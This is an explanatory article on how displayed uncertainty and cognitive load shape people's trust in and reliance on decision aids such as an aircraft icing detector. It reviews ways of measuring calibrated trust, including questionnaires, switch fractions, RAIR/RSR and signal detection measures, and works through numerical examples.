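# How displayed uncertainty and cognitive load shape operators' trust in predictive systems

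## Trust, reliance, uncertainty and cognitive load

A decision aid gives a person a prediction, diagnosis or recommendation and leaves the decision to that person. Icing detectors, weather forecasts and pathologists' image classifiers are all examples, and all are sometimes wrong. Whether people follow a decision aid depends partly on what the display shows about the prediction's uncertainty and partly on how busy they are.

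A pilot descending through cloud towards a runway in a small turboprop may be extending the flaps, holding the glide path and answering the controller when the controls start to feel light and an icing detector shows ice on the tailplane, with 70% confidence. Ice can stall either the wing or the tailplane, which means the air no longer flows smoothly over the surface and it stops producing the force the aircraft needs. For a tail stall, NASA's *A Pilot's Guide to Inflight Icing* advises pulling the yoke back, retracting the flaps and maintaining or reducing thrust. Pulling back is the opposite of what pilots practise for a wing stall. Tail stalls usually happen on approach, when the pilot is already busy, and according to AVweb's *Ice and Tail Stalls* pilots often misdiagnose them. To help pilots deal with icing, Deters, Dimock and Selig simulated a cockpit icing system in which a neural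 network characterised the ice.

Does the 70% figure help this pilot? It might make the pilot doubt a detector that is right, or trust it more because its uncertainty was disclosed. A pilot busy extending the flaps and listening to the controller might not take in the number at all. Researchers have studied versions of this question with pilots, drivers, pathologists and office staff, and the answers depend considerably on how the researchers defined trust.

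### Trust and reliance

In a widely cited definition, *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes trust as a person's attitude that an agent, whether a machine or another person, will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they are vulnerable. Uncertainty and vulnerability matter here because a user who can check every answer without effort has little need to trust the system.

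Reliance here means acting on the aid's output. Lee and See link trust to reliance through a chain taken from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions become behaviour if circumstances allow. Circumstances often don't allow it. An operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, but have no time to switch it on. Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that people also sometimes have to rely on a system they do not much trust. A pilot in cloud whose main attitude indicator has failed will fly by the standby instrument, even if they distrust it, because they cannot see the horizon.

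The distinction between trust and reliance matters in research on busy people because load can change what operators do without changing their attitude. A researcher who measures trust by reliance would then report a change in trust that never happened, and Lee and See name workload among the factors that cause this confusion. Not everyone defines trust as an attitude, as they do. In 1995, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman had defined it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, which is closer to an intention. Two studies can therefore disagree about "trust" partly because they are about different things.

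### Calibrated trust and the ways it fails

Kraus et al. (2019), in *The more you know*, describe calibrated trust as the optimum, where trust corresponds exactly to the system's capabilities and performance. Lee and See call trust above that level overtrust and trust below it distrust.

The matching errors in behaviour are over-reliance, which means following the aid when it is wrong, and under-reliance, which means rejecting it when it is right. Older work calls these misuse and disuse, terms that Parasuraman and Riley set out in 1997. Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course until it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit.

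Parasuraman and Riley blame disuse of automation largely on false alarms, which become common when designers ignore how rare the dangerous condition is. Suppose dangerous ice forms on one flight in 1,000, and a detector catches every case but also goes off on 1% of the safe flights. Pilots will get about ten false alarms for every true one, so ignoring the detector can seem reasonable even though it never misses dangerous ice.

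Users need to tell a system's good predictions from its bad ones, as well as have the right overall level of trust in it. McGuirl and Sarter made this point about aviation in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (2006), where they noted that operators often know only how reliable a system is overall and so struggle to decide case by case. If an aid chooses between two answers and is right 80% of the time, a user who follows it in a random 80% of cases and picks the other answer in the rest seems to have matched reliance to reliability. But that user will be right only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), which is worse than always following the aid.

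A confidence score, which displays the uncertainty of a single prediction, could supply the missing information. Suppose the same aid accurately shows 95% confidence on half of its predictions and 65% on the other half, and a user working alone is right 75% of the time on either half. Always following the aid gives 80% accuracy. Following it only on the 95% cases and using one's own judgement on the rest gives 85%. This gain depends on the user being right more than 65% of the time on the low-confidence cases. Otherwise, the user can see which predictions are less reliable but has no better alternative to following them.

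Lee and See use the term temporal specificity for how closely trust follows momentary changes in what the automation can do. In *Trust Calibration for Joint Human/AI Decision-making in Dynamic and Uncertain Contexts*, Marusich, Files and colleagues report from earlier studies that trust tends to carry over from one moment to the next, that failures change it more than successes do, and that it can lag well behind a change in the system. When a confidence score changes from one prediction to the next, people therefore need to adjust their trust faster than they usually do.

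Automation bias is a form of over-reliance, the tendency to let an aid's output replace one's own search for evidence. The formal definition by Mosier and colleagues, cited in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, covers omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the aid failed to flag it, and commission errors, in which a person follows a wrong instruction from the aid. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011) defines the term more loosely as the tendency to over-rely on automation. Expertise does not fully protect against it. In a mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, wrong suggestions from a simulated AI system cut the accuracy of very experienced readers from 82.3% to 45.5%.

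### Where uncertainty comes from and how displays show it

Marusich and colleagues use the standard terms aleatoric for uncertainty that comes from the data and epistemic for uncertainty that comes from the model. If the sensor readings fit wing ice and tail ice about equally well, the detector's uncertainty is aleatoric, and more training on similar readings would not remove it. If the designers never trained the detector on this type of aircraft, the uncertainty is epistemic, and more data from that type would reduce it. A single percentage on a screen can combine both kinds of uncertainty, and the pilot cannot separate them.

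*Effects of Uncertainty and Cognitive Load on User Trust* (Zhou, Arshad and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes risk, where the possible outcomes have a known distribution, from ambiguity, where the probabilities are unknown. For example, drawing a ball from an urn of red and black balls involves risk if there are known to be 50 of each, and ambiguity if the proportion is undisclosed.

A confidence score should turn ambiguity into risk by giving a probability to a pilot who knew only that the detector might be wrong. This works only if the system's confidence is well calibrated, so that, for example, about 70% of the predictions it makes with 70% confidence are right. Such calibration is a property of the system, separate from whether the pilot's trust is calibrated. If nobody has checked the scores against outcomes, the pilot still faces ambiguity despite the score.

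Designers can express uncertainty in words, numbers or pictures, and Marusich and colleagues find weaknesses in all three. People interpret words such as "probably" as different probabilities, and the meaning also shifts with context. Numbers are more precise, but it is hard to take in several at once and see how they relate. Pictures can show a summary such as an interval, a few sample outcomes or a whole probability distribution, but both experts and lay people misread them. Marusich and colleagues doubt that any single format is best for every task and user. They also warn against mistaking inexperience for inability, since people make better decisions with uncertainty displays when they practise and receive feedback. This concern applies to any experiment in which participants see a new display for only half an hour.

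Displays can also use colour or brightness to convey uncertainty. Lee and See cite an experiment in which brightness indicated how reliable each information source was, and participants gave more weight to the more reliable sources.

None of these displays shows why the aid reached its answer. Information about what the aid is doing and why falls under transparency. Lee and See similarly distinguish performance (what the automation does and how reliably) from process (how it works). Displayed uncertainty is closer to performance. When an experimenter adds an explanation and a confidence score together, any change in trust could come from either.

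### Cognitive load

Cognitive load, or mental workload, is the share of a person's limited working memory and attention that is in use. Working memory holds what someone needs right now, such as the altitude a controller has just read out. A confidence score takes up some of the same space, leaving less for other information.

Experimenters usually impose load in one of three ways. The first is a dual task, in which participants do a second job during the main one. Zhou and colleagues asked people to remember a string of random digits while they worked with a decision aid, and to recite it afterwards. The main task stays the same at every level of load, which makes results easier to compare, but few jobs include a second task like this. The second way is time pressure, which is closer to ordinary work but leaves less time for reading as well as thinking, so participants who ignore a display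 may not have had time to look at it. The third is to make the work harder or add more of it, such as more vehicles to supervise. This most resembles a real control room but is the hardest to interpret, because the extra work can change how often people need the aid and how well they would manage without it.

Researchers mostly measure the load people experience by asking them to rate it. The standard questionnaire is the NASA-TLX (Task Load Index), on which people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. Zhou and colleagues used a simpler nine-point scale of mental effort after each task. Ratings are easy to collect, but people give them after the task and interpret the scales differently.

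The other approach is to measure physiological signals. Pupil size, heart rate and skin conductance all change with mental effort, and researchers can record them continuously without interrupting the work. These signals need a lot of interpretation because they also change for other reasons. Pupils respond to light, and skin conductance rises with fear. For later work, Zhou and colleagues proposed using skin conductance and blood volume pulse as signs of trust rather than mental effort.

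### What the experiments could show

Displayed uncertainty could plausibly either lower or raise trust. A display that keeps showing 60% or 70% reminds users at every decision that the aid can be wrong, when they might otherwise have overlooked an occasional error. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier work in which trust fell as uncertainty rose.

The argument that displaying uncertainty raises trust rests on what users expect. Lee and See report that users who expect perfect automation may stop using it once they find that it errs, and that a small unpredictable fault can damage trust more than a large constant one. People will even rely on faulty automation if they know about the fault beforehand. A display that marks doubtful predictions makes errors less surprising, and users may take it as candour. Zhou and colleagues also cite evidence that uncertainty can raise trust, along with an intermediate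 view from research on business alliances that some uncertainty is necessary for trust to emerge but too much reduces it.

Researchers disagree about load in much the same way. Thinking takes effort, and an aid can reduce it. In *Design Thinking Framework for Integration of Transparency Measures in Time-Critical Decision Support*, Stone, Jessup and colleagues (2022) therefore expect automation bias mostly when users are trying to save mental resources, such as under high workload. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) links complacency, a failure to monitor automation closely enough, to the same conditions, when operators have several tasks at once and manual work competes for their attention.

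However, relying more on the aid under load can be the right choice. In the earlier example, the user who was right 75% of the time alone did best by overriding the low-confidence predictions. If load reduces that figure to 60%, the user would be right 77.5% of the time by overriding those predictions and 80% of the time by always following the aid.

By contrast, Zhou and colleagues propose that people put less trust in what they have not had time to understand. An overloaded user who cannot make sense of an interval or a shaded band would then trust the aid less. The University of Michigan's *Supporting Trust Calibration and Attention Management in Human-Machine Teams* notes that operators who trust a system too little spend too long supervising it and neglect other tasks, which would add to the load that caused the distrust.

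Cognitive load may also make the display irrelevant. Lee and See conclude that the amount of supporting information must fit the time available for the decision. Otherwise, users may rely on the prediction alone and ignore even a carefully designed confidence score.

These ideas lead to different expectations about ratings and behaviour:

| Prediction | Trust ratings | Reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Displayed uncertainty advertises fallibility | Lower with the display | Users reject more predictions, including correct ones |
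| Displayed uncertainty seems candid | Higher with the display | Users keep following the aid after it has erred |
| Load makes people lean on the aid | Need not change | Users follow more predictions, including wrong ones |
| Load breeds distrust | Lower under load, above all with a complicated display | Users reject more predictions |
| Load stops people using the display | Under load, the same with and without it | Under load, users follow low-confidence predictions as often as high-confidence ones |

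Several of these predictions could be true at once. A tired pilot might rate the detector lower than a rested one and still follow it more often, because they have no attention left to consider the alternative. An experimenter who collected only ratings could mistake this for distrust, while one who only counted decisions could mistake it for growing trust. Parasuraman and Riley warned in 1997 that trust, workload and risk interact, and that people differ so much that it is difficult to predict how they will use automation. To separate the predictions, an experimenter has to vary the display and the load in the same study, and record both ratings and decisions.

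## How calibrated trust is measured

### Trust questionnaires

The simplest way to measure how much people trust a decision aid is to ask them. Researchers most often use the questionnaire that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. People rate how much they agree with twelve statements about a system, for example that it is reliable or that they are wary of it, on a seven-point scale. Researchers commonly reverse the scores on the five statements that express distrust, then average all twelve.

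Scharowski and Brühlmann (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, tested whether a single score is enough to measure trust. They had 1,485 people watch interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI systems and rate them. The ratings fit separate scales for trust and distrust, but not a single scale running from one to the other. On a single scale, a pilot who finds an icing detector dependable but stays wary of it could get the same average score as a pilot with no opinion, although the two might respond very differently to an alarm.

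Other scales differ in what they include under trust. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018) describes one that covers only reliance and how rare errors are, and another, for medical diagnostic instruments, whose items are about the health care provider. *Development of a Chinese Human-Automation Trust Scale* (2024) started from Lee and See's model of trust and had nine assessors judge how well each item matched its intended part of the model. They dropped an item on dependability and added one on integrity, so even scales based on the same theory can differ in content.

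A bigger problem is that ratings predict behaviour only loosely. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), even people's ratings of their own reliance on an AI system correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed its advice, so the ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour.

Behaviour can also change while trust ratings stay the same. Johnson (2026), in *Raising the Stakes*, asked 52 people to diagnose a made-up bone disease in pictures of virtual creatures, with advice from an image classifier. The high-stakes group could earn a larger bonus, had to be more accurate to keep it, and read that the disease was life-threatening. Both groups gave the classifier a median trust rating of 3.38, but the high-stakes group over-relied on it more. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites a study with the opposite pattern, in which radiologists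 rated identical advice less favourably when it carried an AI label, although the label changed neither their accuracy nor their reliance.

### Estimated and true accuracy

A trust rating has no natural unit, so nobody can say whether four out of five is the right amount of trust for a detector that is right 80% of the time. If researchers instead ask users to estimate the detector's accuracy, they can subtract the true figure from the estimate to get the gap in percentage points.

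*Trust Measurement using Multimodal Behavioral Analysis and Uncertainty-Aware Trust Calibration* (Chen, 2018) reports an experiment of this kind, which Kun Yu and colleagues published in 2017. Twenty-two people checked drinking glasses on a simulated production line. Their only information about each glass was a light showing an automatic quality monitor's pass or fail recommendation. The monitor sometimes failed good glasses and passed faulty ones. After each decision, participants saw the true condition of the glass, and they rated their trust and estimated both the monitor's accuracy and their own. They completed 30 trials with each of several monitors, whose accuracies ranged from 30% to 90%.

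After one trial, participants' trust in the monitors did not match the monitors' accuracy. After about five, they trusted the more accurate monitors more, and the differences grew until the ratings settled. By the end, participants closely estimated the accuracy of the monitors that were right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. Their estimates for the worst monitors were off by more than 10 points, though they still ranked them correctly. Participants judged their own performance less accurately, and overestimated it with the accurate monitors.

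The researchers also fitted a line to predict reliance, which they measured as the share of decisions that matched the monitor's suggestion:

reliance = 0.0047 × perceived accuracy (in percent) + 0.521

For a monitor that people believe is 90% accurate, the line gives 0.0047 × 90 + 0.521 = 0.944, so about 94% of their decisions match its suggestions. At 50%, which is no better than chance on a two-way choice, the line gives 0.756, or about three decisions in four. At 30% it still gives 0.662, although doing the opposite of what the monitor suggested would have been right 70% of the time. Participants knew roughly how inaccurate the poor monitors were but still mostly followed their suggestions.

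Lee and See use the term "resolution" for how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Trust has poor resolution when a large change in what the automation can do produces only a small change in trust. Reliance followed a similar pattern in the glass experiment. On the fitted line, it rises by only 28 points as perceived accuracy rises from 30% to 90%.

A confidence score should improve the temporal specificity of trust. Lee and See also describe functional specificity, which is how closely trust attaches to a particular part of a system. A pilot whose trust has high functional specificity might trust an icing detector on wing ice but doubt it on tail ice, if that matches the detector's record. With low functional specificity, the pilot has one level of trust for the whole device.

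The glass experiment could not test specificity because each monitor had one fixed accuracy and nothing on the screen marked some suggestions as more doubtful than others. The gap between estimated and true accuracy cannot measure specificity either, because it concerns only a system's overall reliability.

### Agreement and switching

To study individual cases, researchers need to know what people would have done without the aid. Most use the judge-advisor system, a procedure from research on human advice. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) uses a version in which participants read a person's profile, make a yes-or-no prediction and rate their confidence in it. They then see the AI system's prediction with an explanation, and give a final prediction and confidence rating.

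*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) describes the usual measures. The agreement fraction is the share of all final decisions that match the aid's. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements between the person and the aid in which the person changed to the aid's answer.

Suppose a person and an aid each judge 100 cases with two possible answers:

| | Aid right | Aid wrong |
|---|---|---|
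| Person right at first | 45 | 15 |
| Person wrong at first | 35 | 5 |

The aid is right in 80 cases and the unaided person in 60. They disagree in 50 cases; only the aid is right in 35 of these, and only the person is right in the other 15. Suppose two users both start with the person's answers and keep them whenever the aid agrees. User A switches to the aid's answer in 28 of the 35 cases where only the aid is right, and keeps the original answer in 6 of the 15 where only the person is right. User B switches in 33 of the 35 and keeps the original answer in 2 of the 15.

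User A's final answers match the aid's in 87 cases and user B's in 96. These counts overstate both users' dependence on the aid, because a user who never looked at it would have matched it in 50 cases. The switch fraction excludes those 50 cases and is 74% for A (37 of the remaining 50) and 92% for B (46 of 50). B therefore defers to the aid more than A does, but the switch fraction doesn't measure whether that deference is justified.

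Coincidental agreement also affects how to interpret the glass experiment, which measured reliance as agreement with the monitor. Someone who ignored the monitor and guessed would match it about half the time, which is close to the fitted line's constant of 0.521. If participants guessed whenever they were not following the monitor, a match rate of 75.6% means they followed it about 51% of the time, and a match rate of 94.4% means about 89%. In that case, people followed each monitor about as often as they thought it was right. Their reliance would be much more sensitive to accuracy than the raw line suggests, though they would still have done better by always following any monitor that was right more than half the time. The agreement rate alone is not enough to tell whether participants guessed in this way.

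### Weight of advice

When the answer is a quantity, people can move part of the way towards the advice. The weight of advice measures how far:

weight of advice = (final answer − initial answer) ÷ (advice − initial answer)

If a forecaster first expects a low of 4°C, the aid predicts −2°C and the forecaster settles on 1°C, the weight is (1 − 4) ÷ (−2 − 4) = 0.5. A weight of zero means the person ignored the advice, and one means they adopted it completely. For a yes-or-no answer, the weight in each disagreement can only be zero or one, so its average is the switch fraction.

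The best weight to give the aid's advice depends on how accurate the person and the aid are. If both are unbiased and their errors are independent, the weight that minimises the expected squared error is the person's error variance divided by the sum of the two variances. When they are equally accurate, that is 0.5. When the person's typical error is twice the aid's, the person's variance is four times as large, and the best weight is 4 ÷ (4 + 1), or 0.8. An average weight of 0.5 could therefore be ideal in one experiment and too low in another.

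The formula is also unreliable when the initial answer is close to the advice. If they are the same, it divides by zero, and if they differ by a tenth of a degree, a trivial adjustment can produce a huge weight. *Annie, Are You Okay?* notes that people often discount advice more when it is further from their first judgement. So the same person can show a lower weight on harder cases just because their first guesses were further from the advice.

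### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, wanted a measure that takes account of whether the advice was right. They set aside every case in which the person and the aid agreed at first. If the final answer is also the same, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the aid or on themselves. From the disagreements they calculate two ratios:

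- Relative AI reliance (RAIR): of the cases where the person was wrong at first and the aid was right, the share in which the person switched to the right answer.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR): of the cases where the person was right at first and the aid was wrong, the share in which the person kept the right answer.

A perfect user would score 1 on both. The two users in the example compare as follows, next to someone who always follows the aid:

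| Measure | User A | User B | Always follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | 87% | 96% | 100% |
| Switch fraction | 74% | 92% | 100% |
| RAIR | 0.80 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| RSR | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Final accuracy | 79% | 80% | 80% |

User B is more accurate than user A but over-relies more on the aid, accepting 13 of the 15 wrong predictions that A or B could have caught. Neither user is more accurate than the aid alone. Final accuracy is 45 + 35 × RAIR + 15 × RSR, so a user with A's RAIR of 0.80 would have to reject at least 8 of those 15 wrong predictions to exceed the aid's 80%. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* that a team's accuracy cannot show whether people have become better at telling good advice from bad or have just adopted more of the good advice.

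Experiments have produced trade-offs like this. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised RAIR compared with explanations based on features of the case, but lowered RSR compared with no explanation. Mishra and colleagues asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with an AI system that combined photographs and specifications. Showing that the two sources agreed made people follow the system more, although the researchers had set its accuracy at 75% whether or not the sources agreed.

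Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, show how much the other measures can miss. They had 57 people audit 20 alerts from a system that detects cyberattacks on drones, and made the system wrong on six. One group had no explanations, another had a dashboard of them, and the third could ask a chatbot. Trust ratings were almost the same for the chatbot (4.23) and the dashboard (4.20), and so were agreement fractions (0.89 and 0.86). But average RSR was 0.57 without explanations, 0.29 with the dashboard and only 0.11 with the chatbot, whose users gave up nearly all their correct answers when the system contradicted them.

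The difference in RSR between the chatbot and the dashboard is less certain than it looks, because each person's score is based on at most six wrong alerts, and on fewer if they misjudged some of them at the start. Individual scores also varied widely (the standard deviation in the dashboard group was 0.44), and the reported significance test compared all three groups at once. The drop in RSR from no explanations to either kind is much larger.

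To see how widely researchers use such measures, Raees and Papangelis searched for experiments since 2018 that measured appropriate reliance through behaviour, and kept 22 of 729 search results. Ten of these took what the reviewers call the traditional view, counting over-reliance and under-reliance without regard to the person's initial judgment. Ten took the appropriateness view of Schemmer and colleagues, and two took a dominance view, classifying the aid's influence on the person as beneficial or detrimental.

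The choice of view changes the numbers. When the aid is wrong, user A ends up wrong in 14 out of 20 cases on the traditional view, including 5 that A had wrong from the start. The appropriateness view excludes those 5, which leaves 9 out of 15. Even more confusingly, the views use different names for the same behavior. If a person starts with the wrong answer and switches to the aid's right one, the appropriateness view counts this as correct AI reliance, while the dominance view labels it "beneficial over-reliance".

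In 20 of the 22 studies, the participants were novices, mostly laypeople or crowd workers, so these measures are much better established for them than for professionals such as pilots or pathologists. Seven of the studies used a simulated AI system. The reviewers list only one experiment that showed people the system's uncertainty, and it had no effect on appropriate reliance.

### Signal detection measures

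Signal detection theory can be used to measure how well people tell good advice from bad, separately from how readily they accept advice in general. The theory describes how well a detector, human or machine, distinguishes a signal from noise. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) applies its basic form to people working with alarms. In this form, signal and noise each produce a bell curve of evidence, and the sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. When d′ is zero, the detector cannot tell signal from noise.

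Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, treat correct advice as the signal. The hit rate is how often people follow the aid when they disagree with it and it is right, which is the same as RAIR. The false alarm rate is how often they follow it when it is wrong, or 1 − RSR. If z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a proportion p below it, then:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

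c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The second quantity, c, is the response bias, which is negative for people who lean towards accepting advice and positive for people who lean towards rejecting it. User A has a hit rate of 0.80 and a false alarm rate of 0.60, which gives a d′ of 0.59 and a c of −0.55. User B has a d′ of 0.47 and a c of −1.35. So B is slightly worse than A at telling good advice from bad, and gains the extra point of accuracy by accepting more advice, both good and bad.

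Most people in real experiments are reluctant to follow an aid that disagrees with them. Berger and colleagues combined ten datasets with over 41,000 decisions, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. People adopted the aid's answer in only 34% of cases where it disagreed with them and was right, and kept their own answer in 80% of cases where it disagreed and was wrong. Those averages correspond to a d′ of about 0.43, which means people were poor at telling when the aid was right, and a c of about +0.63, which means they were reluctant to follow it. Opposing advice was right in 21% of all cases and wrong in 13%, so on average these people would have been more accurate if they had always switched to the aid's answer.

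Whether a bias is harmful depends on the aid. In one of the ten datasets, on fake hotel reviews, the aid was right 87% of the time and people 51%. Berger and colleagues calculate that people would have done considerably better by taking more of its advice, even with no improvement in discrimination. Some researchers instead measure the influence of advice with odds ratios, which compare the odds of an answer with and without the advice.

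Signal detection measures need plenty of data. If someone accepts all six wrong predictions in an experiment, their false alarm rate is 1, its z value is infinite, and the researcher has to adjust the figures before calculating d′. The basic version also assumes that the two bell curves are equally wide. Like RAIR and RSR, d′ depends on knowing which answers were right, so detecting an operator's misplaced trust in real time requires another method.

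### Separating reliance from discrimination

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object to judging reliance by whether the advice turned out to be right, because a person often cannot know that at the time. They also point to a contradiction in the literature. When a person with an aid does worse than the aid alone, researchers infer that the person should have relied on it more, yet they often find that most individual errors came from accepting wrong advice, which they call over-reliance.

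Their alternative is to compare people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. They define the reliance level as the probability of choosing the aid's answer when it differs from the person's own, which is 74% for user A and 92% for user B. They then work out several scores:

- The rational baseline is the better of always following the aid and always following the person.
- The rational benchmark is the score of someone who uses all the available information to choose between the person's answer and the aid's in each case.
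- The mis-reliant benchmark is the best possible score for someone who has to follow the aid exactly as often as the real user did.

The reliance loss is the difference between the rational benchmark and the mis-reliant benchmark, or the points lost by following the aid too often or too seldom. The discrimination loss is the difference between the mis-reliant benchmark and the user's actual score, or the points lost by following the aid in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the difference between the rational benchmark and the baseline, so a loss of 1 equals everything that combining person and aid could have added.

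To apply this to users A and B, we must assume something about what they could have known. Suppose the display marks the aid's confidence as low in 20 of the 50 disagreements, and that the aid is right in 8 of these and the person in 12. In the other 30, the aid is right in 27. The best strategy is to follow the aid in the 30 and keep one's own answer in the 20, which gives 45 + 27 + 12 = 84% accuracy. Always following the aid gives the baseline of 80%. The appropriate reliance level is 30 of 50, or 60%, so both users over-rely on the aid.

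User A switched 37 times. The best use of 37 switches is to follow the aid in all 30 high-confidence cases and 7 of the others, which would score 82.6% on average. User A loses 1.4 points by switching too often and another 3.6 by switching in the wrong cases. User B switched 46 times, for which the best average score is 80.8%, so B loses 3.2 points by switching too often and 0.8 by switching in the wrong cases. Their final accuracies alone, 79% and 80%, don't show that A needs help spotting which predictions to doubt, while B mainly needs to defer less often.

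If the display had shown nothing to distinguish the 50 disagreements, the best strategy would be to switch to the aid's prediction every time, since the aid is right in 35 of them. The appropriate reliance level would then be 100%, and user B would be under-relying despite having accepted 13 of the 15 wrong predictions.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed three published experiments in this way. In one, participants answered multiple-choice questions from a law school admission test with an aid about as accurate as they were. The original researchers had suspected that explanations failed to help because people over-relied on the aid. The reanalysis confirmed that people followed the aid too often, but nearly all of their lost performance came from following it on the wrong questions. In another experiment, on fake hotel reviews, the aid was so much better than the participants that even an ideal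 decision-maker would have gained almost nothing by consulting both. This made the experiment a poor test of whether people and aids can complement each other.

The method's weak point is its rational benchmark. When every case is different, as with hotel reviews, there are no repeated examples from which to estimate how often the aid is right on cases of that kind. For their main results, Guo and colleagues used an upper bound, which in effect lets the ideal decision-maker know the right answers and so exaggerates how much better people could have done. They also calculated a cautious lower bound by grouping similar cases, and report that their conclusions held. The framework is also limited to choices between the person's answer and the aid's, so it does not apply to someone who settles on a temperature in between. Discrimination loss does not show whether people misjudged the aid or themselves.

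### The effect of asking for a first answer

The switch fraction, weight of advice, RAIR, RSR and Guo and colleagues' reliance level all require an initial answer. In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants made their own decision before seeing the advice. Outside the laboratory, people often see the aid's output from the start. The pilot in the icing example learns of the ice from the detector and has no earlier diagnosis to revise.

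Asking people for their own answer before showing them the aid's advice should make them follow it less. Someone who has committed to an answer may want to stand by it rather than admit a mistake. They have also had to examine the case themselves, so they have their own reasons to weigh against the advice. This may partly explain the low rate at which people adopted correct advice in Berger and colleagues' data. Giving a first answer also takes time and attention, so in experiments on load, the measurement itself adds to the work.

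In the last of the three experiments that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, participants predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some saw an algorithm's prediction along with the case, while others made their own prediction before seeing the algorithm's and could then revise it. The original researchers found no clear difference in accuracy between the groups. In the reanalysis, people who answered first had a lower reliance loss and a level of reliance closer to the appropriate one, but their discrimination loss was slightly higher. Answering first seems to have improved how often they followed the algorithm without helping them see when it was wrong. Experiments that ask for a first answer may therefore underestimate how badly people would misjudge how much to rely on an algorithm in normal use.

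Johnson avoided part of the problem by collecting the first answers in a separate round. Participants diagnosed all the images without the classifier, then saw the same images in a different order with its advice. In pilot tests people did not notice the repetition, so they had little reason to defend an earlier answer. But people are inconsistent, so someone who changes a diagnosis in the second round may have been persuaded by the classifier or may just have looked at the image differently. To tell these apart, a researcher would need another group that judges the images twice without advice.

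## Pilots with an icing detector that reports its own confidence

### The icing task

The icing system in the opening example came from a research programme at the University of Illinois. Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002) explain in *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* that ice thickness is a poor guide to how badly an aircraft will handle. Their system therefore treats the whole aircraft as an ice sensor. A neural network uses the airspeed, the angle at which the wing meets the air, the control positions and the control hinge forces to estimate how much the ice has degraded handling.

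In computer simulations, the network's error exceeded 1% of the difference between a clean and a typically iced aircraft only 0.31% of the time. That accuracy came mainly from the simulated hinge forces, which may be less dependable in a real aircraft. In the experiments with pilots, the aid was right only 70% of the time.

An icing detector could help pilots. Of 386 regional airline pilots who answered a survey by the same project, 93% said they detect ice mainly by looking for it, but pilots cannot see the tailplane from the cockpit and may not see the wings at night.

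Wing and tail stalls need opposite responses. A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle, and ice lowers the angle at which this happens. The pilot has to push the control column forward to reduce the angle, because pulling back deepens the stall. The tailplane normally pushes down, which keeps the nose up. If ice makes it stall, the nose drops, and pushing forward adds to the dive. Pilots under pressure get even the more familiar wing stall wrong. The Flight Safety Foundation describes three turboprop icing accidents that killed 134 people, in which the pilots did not at first reduce the wing's angle.

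### Wrong advice

In an experiment published in 2001, Sarter and Schroeder tested what happens when an icing aid is sometimes wrong. Twenty-seven commercial pilots each flew 20 instrument approaches in a moving simulator that reproduced the shaking of an iced aircraft. There was ice on the wing in eight approaches, on the tail in eight and nowhere in four. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display that showed where the ice was, and nine had a command display that showed how to respond.

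Bragg and colleagues report that pilots stalled 30% of the time without an aid, 18% with accurate advice and 89% with inaccurate advice. If those rates held for every approach, an aid that was right 70% of the time would do more harm than good:

0.7 × 18% + 0.3 × 89% ≈ 39%

Pilots using the aid would match the 30% stall rate of unaided pilots only if the aid were right about 83% of the time. It has to be right this often because a wrong answer raises the stall rate much more than a right answer lowers it. The 83% figure is rough, since the aided stall rates combine the two displays and the unaided rate comes from only nine pilots.

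Wrong advice was especially harmful when it came as a command or when the icing condition was unfamiliar. A pilot with a status display still has to work out the response, and may notice while doing so that the diagnosis doesn't fit the feel of the controls. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. Bragg and colleagues add that a command display may be better when a problem is urgent, and a status display when a wrong action would be very dangerous. A tail stall on approach meets both conditions, so their advice does not settle which display this pilot should have.

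### Confidence that changes from case to case

McGuirl and Sarter kept the icing aid but changed what pilots knew about its reliability. Thirty instructor pilots, in two groups of 15, each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. The fixed group knew only the aid's overall reliability. The updated group also had a trend display of the aid's confidence. *Preventing Misuse and Disuse of Automated Systems* (Price, 2012) describes the display as a line graph covering the current approach and the previous four.

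The updated group had significantly fewer icing-related stalls. Price reports that the fixed group made twice as many errors on the main task, and that its pilots were more likely to follow the aid when they shouldn't have, especially on high-workload approaches. The updated group also estimated the aid's accuracy more closely, even though the fixed group had been told the overall figure.

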